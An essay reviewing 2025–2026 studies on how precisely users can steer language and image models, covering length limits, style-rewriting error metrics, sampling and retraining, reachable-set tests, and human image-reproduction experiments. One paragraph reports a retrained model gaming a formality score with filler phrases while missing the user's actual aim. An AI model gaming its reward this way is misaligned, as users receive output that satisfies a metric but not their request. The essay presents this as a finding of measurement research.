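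The 1,000-word limit is harder to interpret. Grok 4 obeyed it with an answer of 280 words. But all eight models usually write less than 1,000 words anyway, and when given the limit they wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as usual, so they seem to have treated it partly as a target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went 79% of the way from its usual length to 1,000 words, and Grok 4 went 12%. Asking for "about 1,000 words" instead would test whether the models can hit a long target.

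Smaller models can still do badly on short texts. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters exceeded the requested length range in 744 of 800 descriptions before the researchers trained it for the task. Training on examples didn't fully solve the problem. Of 253 overlong descriptions that the trained model wrote when asked for long ones, 232 would have met both the word range and the requested number of sentences if the model had stopped at the end of an earlier sentence.

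Software that stopped the model at such a point recovered much of the loss, but slightly reduced the vocabulary used and the facts mentioned. This is a simple case of what *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) recommends more generally, a mechanism that monitors and corrects the output as the model produces it, because no training procedure can anticipate every situation.

The same image study found that asking for advanced vocabulary made long descriptions 2.7 words longer, and asking for complex syntax made them 1.8 words longer. These effects are tiny, but a regression of vocabulary on requested vocabulary would not detect them.

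### Measuring misses and side effects together

Chang and colleagues designed their rewriting test to catch side effects as well as misses. Each text is a point whose coordinates are its four scores from 0 to 1, for attributes such as reading difficulty and formality. Call the original text $z_0$, the user's goal $z^*$ and the model's rewrite $\hat z$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewrite:

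$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

The error has two parts. One lies along the direction the user asked for, and the other lies at right angles to it. If $e_\parallel$ and $e_\perp$ are the lengths of these two parts, then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{e_\parallel}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{e_\perp}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures how far the output overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction, as a fraction of the movement requested. Orthogonality measures side effects, as a fraction of the actual movement.

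For example, a user wants a text's reading difficulty to rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and its formality to stay at 0.4. The model raises reading difficulty to 0.6 and formality to 0.8. Reading difficulty is 0.1 too low and formality is 0.4 too high, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2}$, or 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved by 0.5 in total, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The user got three quarters of the requested change in reading difficulty, but most of the steering error comes from the unrequested change in formality.

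Neither formula preserves the sign of the error, so a miscalibration of 0.25 could mean a quarter too little or a quarter too much. Researchers who want to advise users should also report the direction of the error.

On the 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452. Picking a random level for every attribute gave 0.770, so the model did respond to the requests. But 0.452 is still a large error, equivalent to about 650 words if it were all in length, or 4.6 school grades if it were all in reading difficulty.

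Larger models were better at changing their output by the amount requested. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because the prompts said "slightly" or "much" instead of giving a number, although Chang and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping the scores into the same broad steps.

Increasing model size reduced side effects much less. Llama 3.3 70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, the best of any model given one attempt, which corresponds to a direction about 46 degrees away from the one the user asked for.

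Many side effects followed the usual correlations between attributes. When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make harder texts more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when the user wanted both attributes to move together and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions, as in "harder to read and less formal". The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same weakness. Users whose preferences match these correlations may never notice it.

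Some of these side effects could be artefacts of the scoring. The formality score counts parts of speech, and when a small language model was asked which of two versions was more formal, it agreed with the score only 73% of the time. Chang and colleagues also compared the models with random choices, not with human editors, who might find it just as hard to make a text more difficult without making it more formal.

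### Rewording, repeating and retraining

The same study tested three ways of reducing the error, starting with rewording the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The original prompts told the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward. Removing that warning and adding specific advice, such as using fewer contractions, lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every wording. The warning seems to have also limited the changes the user did want.

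Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error, a method called best-of-N sampling, worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's median of 0.429 with one attempt. The smaller model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did. Doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031. Software can choose the best rewrite when the target is a formula, but a user with a goal in mind would have to read them all.

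Finally, the researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, in this case for a lower steering error. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, with only one of them to change. The averages on new texts were:

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
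| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

A model that hardly changes the text gets a miscalibration near 1, and the model returned 13% of the texts word for word before training. Copying the text avoids all side effects but doesn't fulfil the request. In the last row, the model with the fewest side effects was also the worst at doing what the user asked, so measuring only one kind of error can be misleading.

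Chang and colleagues also report that training reduced the gap in orthogonality between requests that follow the usual correlation and requests that go against it from 0.114 to 0.005. Most of this came from worse results on requests that follow the correlation, which went from 0.216 to 0.322. Requests that go against it improved only from 0.330 to 0.317, so training made the results more equal but hardly improved control.

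One of their examples also shows how a model can learn to satisfy the scoring formula without achieving the goal behind it. Asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model wrote that someone was "totally getting roasted". It added so many adverbs and filler phrases that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6. The formality score dropped as requested, but an editor would probably reject the result.

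### Which outputs a user can reach at all

Best-of-N sampling found good rewrites that a single request usually missed, but users may be unable to get other outputs however often they try. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit Apple published in January, tests for this with ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to guide systems such as aircraft.

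The reachable set is the set of values that some input can produce from a given starting point (here, an opening message) within a certain number of turns. A model is controllable over a range if it can reach every value in that range from every starting point. In practice, the researchers accept a value if the model can reach it from at least 90% of starting points. Calibration is whether asking for a value produces that value. When users ask the invented letter model for anything from 1 to 1,000 words, the average length of its letters ranges from 121 to 720 words. The model can reach every length in between, but it is badly calibrated because users have to ask for a different length from the one they want.

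To estimate a reachable set, the researchers divide the range into $N$ bins, send random requests and note which bins the outputs land in. Suppose a bin counts as reachable if a random request lands in it with a probability of at least $p$. The chance that $m$ outputs all miss such a bin is at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ requires

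$$m \geq \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and the toolkit also requires at least as many outputs as bins. With 10 bins, $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.05$, the formula gives 103.3, so the researcher needs 104 outputs. (With a single bin it gives 59, the same number as Richter and Papadakis's formula for identical outputs.)

Testing controllability costs far more, because the researcher has to repeat the process from many starting points. The number of starting points is

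$$k \geq \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of starting points that may fail, $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and $\delta_C$ is the risk of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the other two at 0.05, this gives 57 starting points. The risks of error add up over 57 reachable sets, so each one needs a stricter $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.001$, each takes 180 outputs, and the whole test takes 10,260 conversations for a confidence of about 90%.

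These guarantees hold for any model, but only for the kinds of request the researcher sampled. An empty bin means that those requests rarely produce outputs in it, though a cleverer prompt might.

Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models on simple tasks. The following table gives the share of the requested range that each model could reach from at least 90% of starting points, after seeing five examples and taking up to five turns:

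| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0% to 100% | Not all | 100% | 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or odd number | Not all | 100% | Not all |

Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B was the best at formality and the worst at word length, where it often used stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed from too many starting points to count as controllable. A model can therefore score well on average even though users cannot get the right answer in some conversations.

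In the formality test, the user's message after each attempt gave the text's score and the target score, which is more precise feedback than most people could give. Even so, the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it. Without the five examples, none of the three models could reach the full range of formality in five turns, and all tended towards formal text.

Larger Qwen models did better, but the largest, with 14 billion parameters, still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average when given no examples. Choosing a formality level at random would miss by 0.33.

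The image generators had trouble with counting and placement. When asked for up to 20 objects of one kind on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, produced counts that correlated with the requested numbers at more than 0.9, but its median error was 3.5 objects. Like the invented letter model, it responded strongly to the request without matching it accurately. When the request named a corner, the models still tended to put the object in the centre.

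Colour saturation is the strangest case. The study's main text calls it "not controllable", but the detailed results show that the models FLUX-s and SDXL could reach the entire range. The correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so the results had almost no connection to what the user had asked for. A model that chose the saturation at random would pass the same test of controllability, so studies need to report calibration alongside controllability.

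### Steering towards a picture the model has already made

All of these tests use targets that software can measure. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, found a way to test targets that only people can judge. They start from the difference between the best result a user could imagine and the result the user gets, and divide it into two gaps:

$$\underbrace{r^*_{\text{all}} - r^*_{\text{model}}}_{\text{producibility gap}} \; + \; \underbrace{r^*_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{user}}}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

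Here $r$ is how much the user values a result. Suppose a user would rate the ideal picture 10, the best picture the model could make 9, and the picture they end up with 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. Expanding what the model can produce could gain this user at most one point, while making the existing model easier to direct could gain four.

The steerability gap is hard to measure because researchers don't know what the user has in mind or how close the model could come to producing it. Vafa and colleagues solve both problems by generating a picture with the model, showing it to a person, and asking them to reproduce it with the same model. The model has already made the picture, so the producibility gap is zero and any shortfall is a failure of steering.

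The researchers ran this test on ten image generators with 277 people and 554 goal images. Each person had five attempts per image and could revise the prompt after seeing each result. Other people then judged the 2,770 attempts and rated 60% unsatisfactory as substitutes for the goal image, including 27% that would leave the judges "very unsatisfied". Only 10% would leave them "very satisfied".

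Practice within the five attempts helped a little. Judges considered the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The figure ranged from 51% for SD3-large to 74% for Photon-flash.

In 54% of cases, judges thought that a person's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the picture the model made from it. So although people find it hard to describe a picture, they had often included the right details, and the model had failed to act on them.

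To find out how much people were learning, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. They used image similarity software to measure improvement from the first attempt to the best one. With the same number of attempts as the person, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 rewrites they achieved 87%. More than half of the apparent gain in skill could therefore be luck, since only the best of several attempts counts. The rest suggests that people did learn something from the results.

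Randomness in the generator doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Letting people choose the random seed made no significant difference. Forcing one model to use a single seed for the goal and all attempts made it easier to steer but reduced the variety of pictures it could make. Vafa and colleagues recommend measuring both gaps because a model that can make only one picture is perfectly steerable but nearly worthless.

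A smaller version of the test used five language models. People saw a news headline and the model's rewrite of it in another style, then tried to get the model to reproduce that rewrite. They had five attempts for each of 118 headlines. Judges were very satisfied with only about 18% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the target rewrite than the first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

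These language results are weaker evidence than the image results because the researchers prohibited words that appeared in the goal headline but not in the original. They did this to stop people from dictating the answer, but a real user who wants the word "fiasco" in a headline can ask for it.

### Choosing instead of describing

If words are a poor way to describe a picture, it may help to let people choose between images. Vafa and colleagues built a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which the user writes one prompt and then, in each of five rounds, chooses between the current picture and two variations. The program makes the variations by slightly changing the numbers from which the model generates the picture. One version of the program used reinforcement learning with simulated users to learn how large the changes should be, depending on the round and whether the user had accepted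 the last suggestion.

The researchers tested these methods with 500 people, on ordinary pictures and on tile patterns that are hard to describe:

| Method | Ordinary pictures: average gain | Last closer than first | Tile patterns: average gain | Last closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing variations, with learned step size | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

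The gains are measured in points of image similarity. Choosing with a learned step size more than doubled the gain on both kinds of picture. Part of the advantage may come from the option to keep the current picture, which has little to do with pointing. People who chose between pictures always had this option, but people who rewrote prompts were left with their last attempt. A fairer test would compare the best picture from prompt rewriting with the final chosen one. The result is useful to designers either way, because a "keep this one" button is easy to provide.

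Other researchers are trying different controls. *DimSteer* (2026) identifies features of style for each prompt and gives writers sliders for them, so they can adjust qualities they hadn't thought to mention. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) asks visual questions and turns the answers into a prompt. In its tests, a language model with access to the target picture answered in place of the user, and real people may answer less consistently.

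Prompting can work better than controls that bypass the prompt, especially for precise requests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with activation steering, in which a developer changes a model's internal numbers while it is writing. The goals had three levels of detail, for example expressing autonomy, expressing it through the speaker's own choices, and using the word "self-authored". On Gemma 2 9B, prompts scored about 3 out of 4 at every level, on a scale that combined success at the goal with fluency and relevance. The best activation method fell from 2.94 at the broadest level to 1.72 at the most specific, and the other two fell almost to zero. All three models in the study were small, but the pattern makes sense because a general push towards autonomy is unlikely to produce one particular word.

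### Objections and newer models

Most people don't use an image generator to reproduce a given picture. Many start with a rough idea and would be happy with a wide range of results, and some enjoy being surprised. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary pictures disappoint users. It applies better to people who know exactly what they want, such as an illustrator who needs a picture to match five others. The finding that prompts often described the target picture better than the generated one applies more widely, since any user would object to a picture that leaves out what they asked for.

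Users can also fix an output themselves or ask for another. How much this helps depends on how the output missed the request. Cutting 80 words from a cover letter takes a few minutes, but adding 200 words of substance is the work the user wanted to avoid. Regenerating helps when the target lies within the model's normal variation, as it did for the rewrites in best-of-4 sampling. It does little against a strong default, as with the 800-word letter. Vafa and colleagues note that some image generators let users repaint part of a picture. Their test didn't allow this, and a person with that tool would probably get closer to the goal.

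The most serious limitation is the age of the models. Vafa and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and others of that generation, Chang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4.1, and the language models in *GenCtrl* had at most 14 billion parameters. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may have much lower error rates. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's data on word limits are encouraging on this point, though they cover only one easily measured attribute. I expect newer models have improved more on stated targets than on side effects, because larger models in Chang and colleagues' test already showed that difference.

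Scores from the picture test could be misleading when it is rerun on a new generator, because the gopictures users must reproduce come from the model under test. If the new generator can make more intricate pictures, its users get harder goals, and its score could stay the same even if it has become easier to direct. Testing each generator on both its own pictures and a shared set of simple ones that all of them can make would help separate improvements in steering from changes in the difficulty of the goals.
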